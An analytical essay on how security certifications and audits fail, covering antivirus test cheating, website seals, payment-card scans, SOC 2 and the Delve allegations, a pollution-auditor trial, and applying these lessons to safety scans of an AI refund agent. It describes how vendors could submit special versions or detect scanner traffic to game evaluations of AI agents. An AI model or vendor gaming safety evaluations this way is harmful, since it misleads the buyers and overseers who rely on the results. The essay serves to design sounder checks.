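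The closest match to a seller submitting a special version comes from antivirus software. In 2015, three testing laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a product that behaved differently from the one most of its customers used. Their joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, explains that the test version used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, with Qihoo's own engine turned off. The public version in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Customers could change them, but most people don't.

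The laboratories withdrew the certificates they had given Qihoo that year, as reported in The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). Qihoo denied manipulating the tests. It said it had declared the settings when it submitted the software, and that its own engine suited customers with less powerful devices, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also called the laboratories' standards outdated and withdrew from their tests.

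It is unclear how much protection Qihoo's customers lost. The laboratories said the public settings would give "a considerably lower level of protection" and more false alarms. But AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* lists a version labelled with the name of Qihoo's own engine that scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection in December 2014. The gap was much larger in October 2017, when Qihoo's default engine scored 1 and failed certification, while a version using engines from Bitdefender and Avira scored 4 and passed.

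In another case, AV-TEST found that Tencent's antivirus product was skipping certain files and programs based on their names, which made it look faster in performance tests and could leave computers less secure. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reports that the product's performance fell significantly when testers renamed their tools. A buyer could try something similar with an agent scan by changing the names and wording in the scenarios without changing the attacks, then running them on the version that customers use.

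## The record of website seals, payment-card scans and security ratings

Online shops have bought automated security checks for more than 20 years. A shop that passed could display a small image, called a seal, to tell customers that the site was safe. Card companies also required shops to pass regular scans to take card payments. Some researchers have tested these schemes by building a shop full of known faults, paying for a scan, and counting the faults it missed.

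### Who wanted the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that Microsoft and eBay displayed on their sites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. Seeing a seal should raise a customer's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

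Edelman checked this for about half a million popular sites, using test results from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs sites offered and looked for spyware. The table includes a second seal, from BBBOnLine, which had stricter entry requirements.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
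|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a customer who saw it had reason to trust the site slightly less. Edelman found the same pattern after controlling for a site's popularity and type. The pattern was weaker, but still present, among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

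Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Untrustworthy sites had a lot to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe made it easy to get. Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites doesn't show that TRUSTe made any site worse.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe mainly checked privacy policies and SiteAdvisor tested other things. For example, TRUSTe's rules didn't limit the number of emails, and a single address given to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 in a week.

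Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so his findings call for some caution. But TRUSTe's own records also suggest weak enforcement. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a certified site to change anything.

The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal worked is weaker than the table suggests, because with only three untrustworthy sites, the difference could be luck. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate was in the opposite direction, though it wasn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine's stricter checks also made it slow. It issued only 631 certificates and then closed the programme to new applicants.

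### Seals for sites that failed

ControlScan, an Atlanta company, sold website seals with names like "Verified Secure". In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, sued ControlScan.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), a site didn't qualify for Verified Secure if a scan found a severe weakness. From about July 2007, ControlScan gave such sites a "Registered Member" seal instead, which showed a prize ribbon. Customers who clicked on it read that the site was working towards the payment-card security standard. ControlScan didn't check whether this was true, and the site could keep the seal indefinitely. Similarly, a site that had posted a privacy policy could get a "Privacy Protected" seal, and one that hadn't could get "Privacy Reviewed".

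Each seal also displayed the current date. ControlScan scanned some of the sites once a week and never rechecked others.

ControlScan settled without admitting it had broken the law. The settlement suspended a $750,000 judgment because the company couldn't pay, and the founder gave up $102,000, according to the FTC (2010).

ControlScan's scans found some weaknesses, but the company still gave badges to websites with bad results. A buyer who sees a badge on an AI agent should therefore ask what the agent would have received if it had failed the scan.

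The FTC's later case against TRUSTe concerned out-of-date seals. TRUSTe told the public it recertified every company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) later finalized an order barring TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

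### Eight seals for one faulty shop

The most direct test of security seals is *Clubbing Seals* (2014), by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues. They built an online shop with 12 known flaws and got seals or free trials from eight companies. One flaw was SQL injection, a type of flaw CodeWall later found in McKinsey's Lilli. Several others let an attacker run code in a customer's browser, and one was a hidden link to malware.

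The best of the eight scans found five of the 11 flaws it was meant to cover, and two scans found nothing. Those two looked for open network ports and certain files, so they had little chance of finding flaws in the shop's own pages. Only four scans found a textbook case of SQL injection. A shop that bought all eight seals would still have had four flaws that no scan reported.

Three scanners that security testers commonly use did better than the seal companies' scans, each finding five or six of 11 flaws. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that seal companies may have made their scans less sensitive on purpose, because a false alarm could remove the seal from a paying customer's site.

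The team also compared 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 similar sites that didn't. It checked nine signs of good or bad security practice and found significant differences in three. Sites with seals did better on one (protecting cookies from theft by scripts) and worse on two. The comparison didn't measure break-ins, but it gives no reason to think that sites with seals were more careful overall.

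Finally, the team asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. With one working day for each site, the team found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops among them, it could order goods at any price it chose. The nine sites may not be typical, but a scan that can't log in or test how a shopping basket works would probably miss faults like these on any site.

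Van Goethem and colleagues also found that they could pass every seal scan by adding two lines to their web server's settings. The scans came from recognisable internet addresses, so the server could send the scanners to a harmless page and show everyone else the faulty shop. An agent vendor could pick out a scan vendor's messages in the same way. They recommend sometimes scanning from addresses that can't be traced to the scan vendor and comparing the results.

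An honest public seal also helps attackers. Most of the seals became invisible if a site didn't fix a flaw in time. The team checked 8,302 sites every day for two months and saw seals appear or disappear on 333 of them. An attacker could watch for the same changes and concentrate on sites that had just lost their seals. A public grade for the refund agent would create a similar risk if it suddenly fell from A to C. A vendor could avoid this by showing results privately to buyers.

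### Scans that card companies require

Seals were optional, but a shop that wants to take card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. The major card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed a council to maintain it. To show their bank that they comply, most shops fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a scan at least every three months. Only large shops also need an on-site audit.

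Approved scanning vendors run the payment-card scans, which cover internet-facing systems such as web servers, according to the council's guide (PCI SSC, 2024). To be approved, a vendor must pass a test on a system that the council supervises, but agent scan vendors have no equivalent approval process.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well payment-card scans worked. They built an online shop with 35 faults, 29 of which were detectable from outside. A shop had to fix 26 of those 29 to comply. The team ordered scans from six services, which the paper does not name. For each service, they fixed only what it demanded and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

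| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Faults found, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have the same results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's technology, at about a sixth of the price.

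All six services certified the shop while it still had major faults, sometimes after detecting those faults. Every service found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues count five of the six services as breaking the guidelines in the body of the paper, but all six in the abstract.

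Scanner 2, the strictest service, wrongly reported SQL injection in the feature that let customers choose a currency. The team had to rewrite harmless code to get the certificate, and a real shop would have had to pay someone to do the same.

The team then ran 17 non-intrusive checks on 1,203 live sites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from compliance. That figure overstates the danger. The most common such fault, on 63% of sites, was loading outside scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them. Only 5% exposed a database to the internet, and none of those used the default password.

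Rahaman and colleagues also assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan. But the council's later guidance indicates that shops that fully outsourced their payments generally didn't need one at the time. Some of the 1,203 sites may therefore never have had a scan, so the survey is weaker evidence about scan quality than the experiment.

Even a perfect outside scan would have covered only a small part of the standard. The team judged that such a scan could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions (9%) in the longest questionnaire for merchants. The retailer Target counted as compliant in 2013, when thieves stole details of 40 million cards because of weaknesses inside its network that an outside scan wouldn't have detected.

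When the team reported its findings, the council passed them to the companies that run its approval tests. The council said that it kept changing the tests to stop vendors from gaming them, and that it warned or removed vendors after their customers complained. Those precautions are sensible, but the approved services in the experiment had presumably passed those tests and still let serious faults through.

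### What has changed since 2019

The council released version 4 of the standard in 2022. It retired the previous version on March 31, 2024, and further requirements took effect a year later, according to PCI SSC (2023).

The new version requires scans for many more online shops, including those that send customers to an outside payment page. PCI SSC explains in its announcement of a guide to the scans that criminals were attacking such shops "at alarming rates". An attacker who controls the shop's page can change the link to send customers to a fake payment form.

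The standard now also requires authenticated scanning, in which the scanner logs in to the systems it tests. This became mandatory after March 31, 2025, according to the accounting firm BDO. Logging in should reveal faults that are invisible from outside, but the rule applies only to scans inside a company's network, not to the outside scans that approved vendors run.

The questionnaire for shops that outsource their payments no longer includes two requirements about protecting payment pages. The council removed them in January 2025 after businesses complained that they were too complex, though both remain in the standard. Malone (2025) explains in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* that these shops must instead confirm that their site isn't open to attack through scripts. But script problems were the most common serious fault in the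 2019 survey, and a small shop may not know how to tell whether its site has one.

The standard has begun to deal with AI too. Malone (2026), in *Just Published*, announced guidance on securing AI systems that handle payments. Pogorelec (2026), in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, reports that the guidance calls for a person to approve an AI agent's actions that involve cardholder data. The shop's $100 rule requires approval only for large refunds, so it may be looser than the guidance if the refund agent works with card details.

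### Ratings that predict breaches

Security ratings have a better record as predictions. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate whole organisations from signs that anyone can observe on the internet, including outdated software, badly configured servers and computers that send spam. The rating companies don't need an organisation's permission, so the organisation can't choose which result to publish.

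*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) showed that measurements of an organisation's network can help predict security incidents. Its model was trained on 258 such measurements and more than 1,000 reported incidents. It correctly identified about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 companies will have a breach next year. At those rates, the model would flag 180 of them and 980 others, so fewer than one in six of the flagged companies would have a breach. An insurer could still use the prediction to set prices, because the flagged companies are almost eight times as likely to have a breach as the average company. But a buyer who rejected every flagged supplier would mostly reject companies that would not have a breach that year.

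The commercial evidence is similar but comes from less neutral sources. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported a statistically significant link between Bitsight's ratings and security incidents, a finding Bitsight uses in its marketing. SecurityScorecard has advertised that companies it rates F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those it rates A.

Company size may explain part of these links. A large company has more computers that can show signs of trouble, and its breaches are more likely to reach the news. A link also doesn't show that raising the rating makes a company safer. For example, a company might get a better rating by hiding the version number of its outdated software, but that wouldn't protect its customers as replacing the software would.

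### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and defences against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, which an outside assessor reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

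The UK government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But the government sponsors the scheme, and careful organisations are more likely to apply, so the figure may overstate the scheme's effect.

An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 100 firms each year and careless ones make 16. If every certified firm is careful and three quarters of the others are careless, the uncertified firms will make about 12 claims per 100. The certified firms' claim rate will then be 92% lower even if the certificate changes nothing. But this example requires careless firms to be 16 times as risky as careful ones, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

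The figure could also make certified organisations look safer than they are. Many small UK organisations receive cyber insurance automatically with their certificate, and some may forget they have it and never make a claim. A better test would be to offer help with certification to a random half of a group of similar firms, then compare the losses of the two halves.

Some benefit is still likely, because many attackers look for any organisation with an old, known weakness, and prompt updates remove those weaknesses. The updates protect a firm just as well when it installs them only to get the certificate.

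### What the better schemes had in common

Cyber Essentials requires specific protections, so preparing for the check makes an organisation safer. But a TRUSTe applicant could pass by improving its privacy policy without changing the rest of its business. An agent scan could follow the Cyber Essentials model by requiring a refund limit in the payment software as well as good results on test messages about refunds.

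A useful scheme must also be able to fail applicants. ControlScan had a seal even for sites that failed, and the payment-card scanners passed a shop even after detecting its open database. BBBOnLine rejected more applicants but certified few sites. A scan vendor would face the same trade-off if it added human checks to every test. It could instead reserve those checks for agents that control money or sensitive data.

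It also helps if the people who use a result suffer when it is wrong, as insurers do. Banks could check merchants' scan reports closely, but Rahaman and colleagues suspect that they didn't, since it would have meant reading millions of documents every quarter. The researchers recommend automating that work. They also note that a merchant who lied on the questionnaire seemed to face no direct legal penalty, only a possible fine from the card company after a breach.

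### Why agents are harder to certify

A website can change between quarterly scans, but its owner usually knows about the change. A model provider can change the refund agent without telling the shop, so a three-month-old score could be out of date without the shop knowing. Scanning after every known change would miss these unannounced changes, so the shop would also need frequent regular scans.

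Website faults are also more consistent than agent faults. If a shop runs a version of a program with a known weakness, any competent scan that looks for that version will find it every time, and one repeat scan can confirm that an update has fixed it. An agent's answers vary, so one clean repeat scan would be weak evidence that a repair had worked.

The card council can tell vendors what to look for because security researchers maintain public lists of known software weaknesses, with severity scores from 0 to 10. The council generally requires a fix for anything that scores 4 or more. Nobody could list every sentence that might persuade an AI agent to pay the wrong person. Broad categories such as OWASP's are useful, but two scans can cover the same category with completely different attacks.

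Repairs also differ in how much they prevent. Closing the database port shuts out every attacker who relied on it, but an agent trained to refuse one fraudulent message may still act on others.

The planted-fault experiments would still work well for agents, and a buyer could run a small one. The shop could make a test copy of its refund agent, remove the $100 approval rule, and have the scan vendor test both versions without telling the vendor which is which. If the two versions get similar scores, the scan isn't measuring the risk the shop cares about most.

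## The record of paid audits, and a trial of changing who pays

An audit costs more than an automated scan partly because a trained person is supposed to check the evidence by hand and sign a conclusion. But the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose a different one next year. A randomised trial in India tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

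Business customers often ask a company that handles their data for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which describes the company's security controls and gives an auditor's opinion of them. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the opinion.

The company and the auditor write different parts of the report. The table follows the structure described in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), with invented examples for the vendor of the online shop's refund agent.

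| Part of the report | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | The controls were suitable and worked |
| Management's assertion | Company | A signed statement that the description is accurate |
| System description | Company | Where the agent stores customer data and who can change its settings |
| Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls; auditor tests them | Two people must approve any change to the refund limit; the auditor found both approvals for 25 changes out of 25 |
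| Other information (optional) | Company | Why one control didn't work in March |

Nexurion's *Enterprise procurement, cleared* explains that a Type I report covers only whether the controls are well designed, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. For a Type I report, the auditor would confirm that the two-person rule exists, and for a Type II report, the auditor would also check a sample of real changes. If the auditor picks 25 changes at random and finds both approvals every time, up to about 11% of all changes could still have lacked an approval, by the same calculation as for a scan with no successful attacks.

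A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, or only some of these. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA therefore stresses in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy) that SOC 2 is not a certification. Two companies with clean reports may have passed very different tests, so a buyer has to read the report to learn what the auditor checked.

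According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits*, organisations use SOC reports to learn about a supplier's controls and sometimes to decide whether to do business with it. But DeepDelver, writing as an employee of a company with a SOC 2 report, found that quite a few large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the evidence behind it, such as penetration test results, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't provide this.

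### Pressure on the auditors

Many companies now prepare for an audit with software that collects evidence and supplies draft policies. This can improve an audit, because software that reads a company's settings directly provides more reliable evidence than screenshots. But the software vendors also refer customers to auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if most of its clients come from one vendor, or if that vendor sets the deadline or the audit fee.

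In February 2026, before the best-known case became public, auditors were complaining about template reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that any five reports from some firms would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, and the software companies reply that they have made SOC 2 cheaper and easier to get.

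### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a compliance start-up that investors valued at $300 million. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of its customers, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing real checks. The group based these allegations partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports.

A text search found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. The widely repeated allegation that those 493 reports were nearly identical is based on this search, but it goes further than what the search found. The sentence comes from the system description, where companies often start from a template, so its repetition doesn't show that the auditors did anything wrong.

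The test results are much stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports in the leak had the same test procedures and conclusions, which only the auditor should write. Each report listed the same four controls as impossible to test. One was a rule about announcing changes in key staff, which the auditor supposedly couldn't test because there had been none. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through its three-month audit period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about one in 600,000. Another conclusion had the same missing word in every report.

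Some reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its company. Delve's chief executive told customers that the leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. Even so, giving an auditor the conclusions before the work begins is a poor way to run an audit.

DeepDelver's account also describes the customer's own conduct. When the customer threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test. The customer then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. It wanted the report to help it win business, much as an agent vendor wants a good safety score.

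Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said on March 20 that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, and that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. Kaushik later acknowledged in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company grew quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits, and stopped all automation that interacts with audits.

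Kaushik also says that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences, stole the data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it wouldn't make the reports genuine. Kaushik's defence of templates covers policies, which customers are supposed to adapt, and doesn't explain why the auditors' test results were identical.

### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) described the allegations as unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since.

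The customers may face legal trouble first. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. A class action filed on April 1 accuses Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, of failing to maintain basic security. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) connects Mercor's troubles to a compliance start-up, but the lawsuit it describes concerns Mercor's own conduct. A bad audit also doesn't prove that a company is insecure. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape, a Delve customer, says its controls exist whether or not Delve checked them properly.

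The AICPA has acted on the wider problem without naming Delve. Firms that do these audits must have another firm review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The AICPA now advises peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as audits that finish implausibly fast, they should consider comparing several reports, often about five. Identical risk assessments and tests across reports can mean the audits broke professional standards, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains.

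Comparing five reports is an easy way to catch a firm that copies most of its work. If half of a firm's reports come from one template, five random reports will include at least two copies about 81% of the time. If only one report in ten is a copy, the chance falls to 8%. Three years is also a long wait when a firm can sign hundreds of reports a year.

### LiteLLM's certificates and its breach

LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its website advertised certification for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, an international security standard, and Delve had reportedly handled the certification work. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of its software containing malware that stole passwords and access keys.

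The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). TechInformed reports that a week later, developers downloaded LiteLLM about 3.5 million times in one day. At that rate, they would download it nearly 100,000 times in 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would be of older, safe versions.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically as part of its release process. Someone had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's systems accepted new versions of Trivy without review and stored long-lived release passwords where the scanner could reach them.

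An honest audit might have caught those weaknesses, since SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing suppliers, but it might also have missed them. An auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM scanned its code before every release and counted this as a working control, although attackers later got in through the scanner. A SOC 2 report covers particular controls over a past period, and the auditor tests only a sample of them, so it can't guarantee that a company has no other weakness or that a supplier won't have a breach next month. For the same reason, the breach doesn't prove that LiteLLM's earlier audit was fake.

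LiteLLM later recertified with help from Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and now has a new SOC 2 Type II report (*Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). It also rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The rebuilt process should do more than the new report to prevent a similar attack.

### Laboratories that compete for payment terminals

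Competition can lower audit standards even when no auditor fakes anything. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines how the banking industry certifies its equipment, including the terminals where customers insert a card and type a PIN. The manufacturer typically chooses and pays the private laboratory that evaluates its terminal. Laboratories that want repeat business have a reason to be quick and cheap and to avoid finding expensive problems. A strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one even if both follow the written rules.

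In 2008, researchers at Cambridge, including Murdoch and Anderson, showed that they could tap two card terminal models that were common in Britain and had passed their evaluations. Both models were supposed to detect tampering, but the team could attach a wire to the connection between card and terminal without triggering the protection. On one model, a bent paper clip was enough. The wire picked up the card details and the PIN, which a criminal could use to make a working copy of the card's magnetic strip.

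The British banking industry had described the terminals as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The word sounded like a government-backed certificate, but the British authority that issues those certificates hadn't certified the terminals. The evaluation reports were also secret, so outsiders couldn't check what the laboratories had tried.

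These cases show that evaluated terminals could have serious flaws, but not how much competition between laboratories was to blame. A laboratory paid by the government might have missed the paper-clip attack too. Separating the effect of who pays from the effect of skill requires an experiment.

### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a change in who pays pollution auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator can close a factory that pollutes heavily, so factories want low readings, and an auditor that reports high ones may not get hired again.

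The team worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups for two years. Of these, 240 kept the existing system and the other 233 got a package of reforms.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements |
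| Rechecks | Auditors didn't expect any | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks |

The team also sent engineers to measure pollution at some factories under the existing system, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

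Under the reforms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed system. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from the factories that polluted the most, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it could see accurate figures.

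This trial is stronger evidence than the comparisons of websites with and without seals, or of firms with and without Cyber Essentials. Careful factories couldn't choose to join the reformed group, so the difference between the groups must come from the reforms or from chance. The trial can't cleanly separate the effects of the reforms, because the factories got them as a package. It also took place in one state, under a regulator that could punish factories for what the auditors found.

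### AIUC-1, a certificate from an insurance start-up

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, its certificate for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes it as an attempt to create a SOC 2 for agents. AIUC-1 covers risks that an ordinary SOC 2 report doesn't, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by an agent. It has more than 50 controls under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

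AIUC runs the technical tests on the agent, and an outside auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. Schellman, O'Brien's firm, was the first auditor AIUC approved. Audits are annual, with new technical tests every quarter. If a model provider changes the refund agent's model on a random day, the next test will be about six and a half weeks away on average. That is much better than waiting for an annual audit, but a thief could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

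The agent vendor chooses its auditor, as a factory did under Gujarat's old system, so auditors have a reason to keep vendors happy. The vendor also decides which agent to certify and which tools the audit covers, because AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent. A vendor could certify a version of its support agent that only answers questions and sell the shop one that issues refunds. It can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, model and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

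AIUC writes the rules, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents. Critics see a conflict of interest at every step, as with credit ratings that the issuer pays for. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, since it would lose money on claims caused by certified agents.

The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Suppose AIUC would earn $40,000 a year, after its normal costs, from certifying and insuring the refund agent's vendor, but the agent has a hidden weakness that adds $100,000 a year in expected claims. If AIUC pays every claim itself, it will lose $60,000 a year and should want to find the weakness. If it passes 80% of the claims on to larger insurers, as insurance start-ups often do, it will still make $20,000 a year. The larger insurers would then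 have the stronger interest in accurate tests and could demand to see the results.

An insurer also gains from knowing about a weakness without disclosing it. It could issue the certificate and charge the vendor a higher premium. That would protect the insurer, but the shop would not learn of the weakness unless it could see the premium.

An insurer also has no stake in losses that its policy doesn't cover. If a breach costs the shop's customers $10 million and the policy is capped at $1 million, the insurer pays for at most a tenth of the damage. A young company may also certify many agents before the first large claim arrives, so rare disasters are a weak check on it.

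Even so, AIUC is in a better position than a scan vendor that loses nothing when its customers' agents fail. If AIUC publishes its claims data, including claims involving agents that failed a quarterly test, buyers will have much better evidence than any scan vendor offers now.

### Which reforms could work for agent scans

Random rechecks are the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. A person, or a second team with different tools, would retest a random sample of scanned agents. The recheck should use the version that customers use, which would also catch vendors that submit a special version for testing.

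To illustrate the cost with invented figures, suppose an insurer or a large online marketplace requires scans of 100 agents, at $3,000 each. It pays human testers $2,000 a day to spend two days on each of 20 randomly chosen agents, and spends $50,000 a year running the scheme.

| Item | Total cost | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scans | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| 20 rechecks | $80,000 | $800 |
| Administration | $50,000 | $500 |
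| Total | $430,000 | $4,300 |

The scheme costs 43% more than the scans alone, mostly because of the rechecks. If a scan vendor inflated the scores of 10 agents, testers would have about a 90% chance of rechecking at least one of them. They might still miss the problem, so a careful scheme would have them recheck more of the agents that can move money or read sensitive data.

An agent's results vary from test to test, so a difference between the scan and the recheck on one agent may be due to chance. If a vendor's scan scores are better than the recheck scores for 18 out of 20 agents, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the scan may be weak rather than dishonest. An honest scan can miss a fault because nobody has thought to test for it, whereas Gujarat's auditors could already measure pollution correctly.

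Paying for accuracy could help with both problems. The organiser could hold back part of each fee and pay it only if the scan agrees with the recheck. A scan vendor would then earn more by adding scenarios for the faults that human testers keep finding, such as refunds for the wrong pair of shoes. This payment must depend on false alarms as well as missed faults, or vendors would report everything slightly suspicious.

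A central fund is also practical, because agent vendors could pay it the same fees they now pay scan vendors. The difficulty is getting agent vendors to join. A factory in Gujarat couldn't avoid the audit, but an agent vendor that dislikes a strict scheme can buy an easier badge elsewhere. The organiser therefore needs to offer something they want, such as insurance, a place in a marketplace, or a contract with a large company.

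Random assignment would be the hardest reform to copy. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants against the same legal limits, but scan vendors use different attacks, judges and scoring rules. With random assignment, some agents would look safer only because they got an easier scan. Each agent vendor might also have to connect its agent to an unfamiliar scanner every year and trust a new company with its system prompt. A shared method like RiskRubric's, where several organisations run their own scanners, would make random assignment fairer if the scanners gave similar results on the same agents.

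AIUC could introduce random assignment more easily, since its auditors already follow one set of rules. Once it has approved enough auditors for the choice to matter, it would only have to stop letting agent vendors choose among them. Random assignment wouldn't make AIUC's own technical tests independent, so an outside team would still have to recheck those.

A single shop can get some of the same benefits without a scheme. It can choose and pay the scan vendor itself, then hire a tester for two days to attack the agent by hand. At the prices in the example, this would cost $7,000, which could be worth it for an agent that can issue refunds all day without supervision but is hard to justify for one that only answers questions about opening hours.
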